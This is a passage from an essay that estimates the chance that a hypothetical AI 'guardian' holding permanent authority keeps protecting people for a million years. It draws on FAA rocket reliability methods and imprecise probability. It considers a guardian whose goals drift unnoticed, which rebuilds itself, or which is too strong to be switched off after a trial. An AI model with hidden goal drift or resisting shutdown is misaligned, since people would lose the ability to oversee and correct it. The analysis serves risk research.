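| 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 million, each order of magnitude equally likely | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

All four forecasters saw the same thousand years without a failure. This record raised every estimate, in one case a thousandfold, but the final estimates still range from 0.1% to 56%. The second and third forecasters differ only in the lowest rate they were willing to consider, and they can't tell from the record which of them was right.

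A clean record may also contain fewer tests than it seems. A guardian that has run for 1,000 years has shown that it doesn't break down easily. But if a serious threat arises only once in 500 years, the guardian has probably faced about two, and one that can stop only half of such threats would have a 1 in 4 chance of stopping both. A guardian whose goals have already changed may also behave as before until an unusual situation reveals the difference, so a failure may have happened without anyone noticing.

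### When the guardian changes itself

A record is useful only if the system it describes is still running. The FAA's draft guidance treats this as an ordinary problem for rockets. Earlier flights still count after minor changes, such as a refined guidance algorithm, and after most repairs following an accident. A much larger stage, a new kind of engine or a switch from human to automatic control can make them less relevant or irrelevant. For example, SpaceX couldn't simply apply the flight history of its Falcon 1 to the larger Falcon 9. An operator can give older flights a weight between 0, for a completely dissimilar vehicle, and 1, for an equivalent one.

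A guardian that rewrites its own software might make much larger changes than these. Suppose it redesigns itself after 1,000 years, and the forecaster counts each earlier year as a tenth of a year for the new version. The record is worth 100 years, and the combined weight on species and machines falls from 99% to 35%. If the earlier years count for nothing, the combined weight returns to the original 20%.

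Forbidding large changes would force a guardian to meet new threats with old abilities. Its record could still lose relevance, because a changing world can take it outside its tested conditions even if its code stays the same. The 2005 guide notes that a part may be very reliable under some conditions and less so outside them, as the Shuttle's booster seals were in the cold.

If a guardian has rebuilt itself 50 times in 1,000 years and still protects people, its supporters could fairly cite that record as evidence that it is good at rebuilding itself. The FAA similarly gives credit for a developer's experience. But 50 successes are a small sample. Under the starting assumption used in the last row of the table, the next redesign has a 1 in 52 chance of failing. At one redesign every 20 years, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year. To keep this source of failure below 1 in 10 million a year, each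 redesign would need a failure chance of less than 1 in 500,000.

### Reporting a range

A forecaster who can't defend a single number can report a range. Imprecise probability theory represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities that the person considers reasonable on the evidence. Kyburg's ranges came from the frequencies within a class, but a range can also come from uncertainty about the weights.

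Suppose a forecaster will say only that the species class deserves a weight between 0 and 0.3 and the machine class a weight between 0 and 0.1, with organisations taking the rest. The guardian's chance of lasting a million years is then between almost zero and 21%. This range is less informative than a single figure of 10.5%, but it doesn't overstate what the forecaster knows. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that standard scoring rules are based on the assumption that each forecaster has one true belief, and so encourage someone with a wide range to report its average.

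Evidence can widen a range of estimates. After 1,000 years without failure, this forecaster's range for the guardian's chance of surviving the next million years is much wider than before, running from practically nil to more than 99%. The bottom hasn't moved because one weighting in the set gives the durable classes no weight, and no record can raise a weight of zero. The top has risen sharply because another weighting gives weight to the machine but none to species, so the machine is the only class left that can explain the guardian's survival.

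The forecaster can fix this by making stronger assumptions at the start. With minimum weights of 0.05 for species and 0.01 for the machine, the initial range is 3% to 21%, and after the same 1,000 years it becomes 39% to 79%. The range is still wide, but it has moved in a sensible direction. The minimum weights are also judgements, and someone who thinks a machine-like guardian is impossible will reject them.

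Some evidence could narrow the range before anyone builds a guardian:

- a count of how often AI agents depart from their instructions, with the total hours they ran
- a comparison of AI developers' reliability claims with what later happened
- tests of whether the goals of long-running AI systems change as they learn
- a reliable way to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, instead of inferring them from its behaviour

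The first two would mainly help estimate the risk in the early years and decide how far to trust a designer. Only the last two bear on whether a very low failure rate is possible, which a million-year forecast depends on. Even good results from those two would not show whether a guardian might meet a stronger rival.

### Whether a wide range can guide a decision

Whether a range from practically zero to 21% is precise enough depends on the decision. If a government would hand over permanent authority only to a guardian with at least an even chance of lasting a million years, every value in the range is too low, and the government would refuse. If it would accept 10%, the range doesn't settle the matter. Replacing the range with a single figure of 10.5% would settle it only by hiding how easily the figure could have been 5% or 15%.

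When the range doesn't settle a choice, people can act on its more cautious end. In its 2005 guide, the FAA did this for rockets with fewer than two flights. Experienced developers had failed in 5 of 18 attempts, or 28%, but the FAA told analysts to start from the upper limit of a 60% confidence interval, about 40%.

Which end of a range is cautious depends on which error would do more harm. In an example from the FAA's draft guidance, an operator knows only that the first stage accounts for 40% to 60% of a rocket's failure risk and the second stage for the rest. The operator should assume 60% for the first stage at Vandenberg, where a first-stage failure endangers more people, and 40% at Cape Canaveral, where a second-stage failure does. People considering a guardian could disagree in the same way, since those who fear depending on it would plan for the lowest survival probability, while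 those who fear a catastrophe without it would worry more about underestimating that probability.

Critics of imprecise probability also argue that it can lead people to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone puts the chance that a guardian lasts 200 years at between 10% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if it fails and costs $10 if it lasts, and a second pays $15 if it lasts and costs $10 if it fails. A cautious person will refuse the first because it loses on average if the chance of survival is 80%, and refuse the second because it loses on average if the chance is 10%. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. The usual reply is that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming will consider them together. That works for bets announced in advance, but decisions about a guardian might arrive one at a time over centuries.

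Another response is to choose actions that people can reverse, such as a trial period, while they wait for better evidence. In the four-class example, a guardian has a 26% chance of failing within 50 years, so a trial of that length might well expose a fragile one. If the guardian lasted the full 50 years, the weight on the two durable classes would rise only from 20% to 27%. People would also need to be able to switch it off at the end of the trial, which may be hard if it is strong enough to stop everyone else from doing so.
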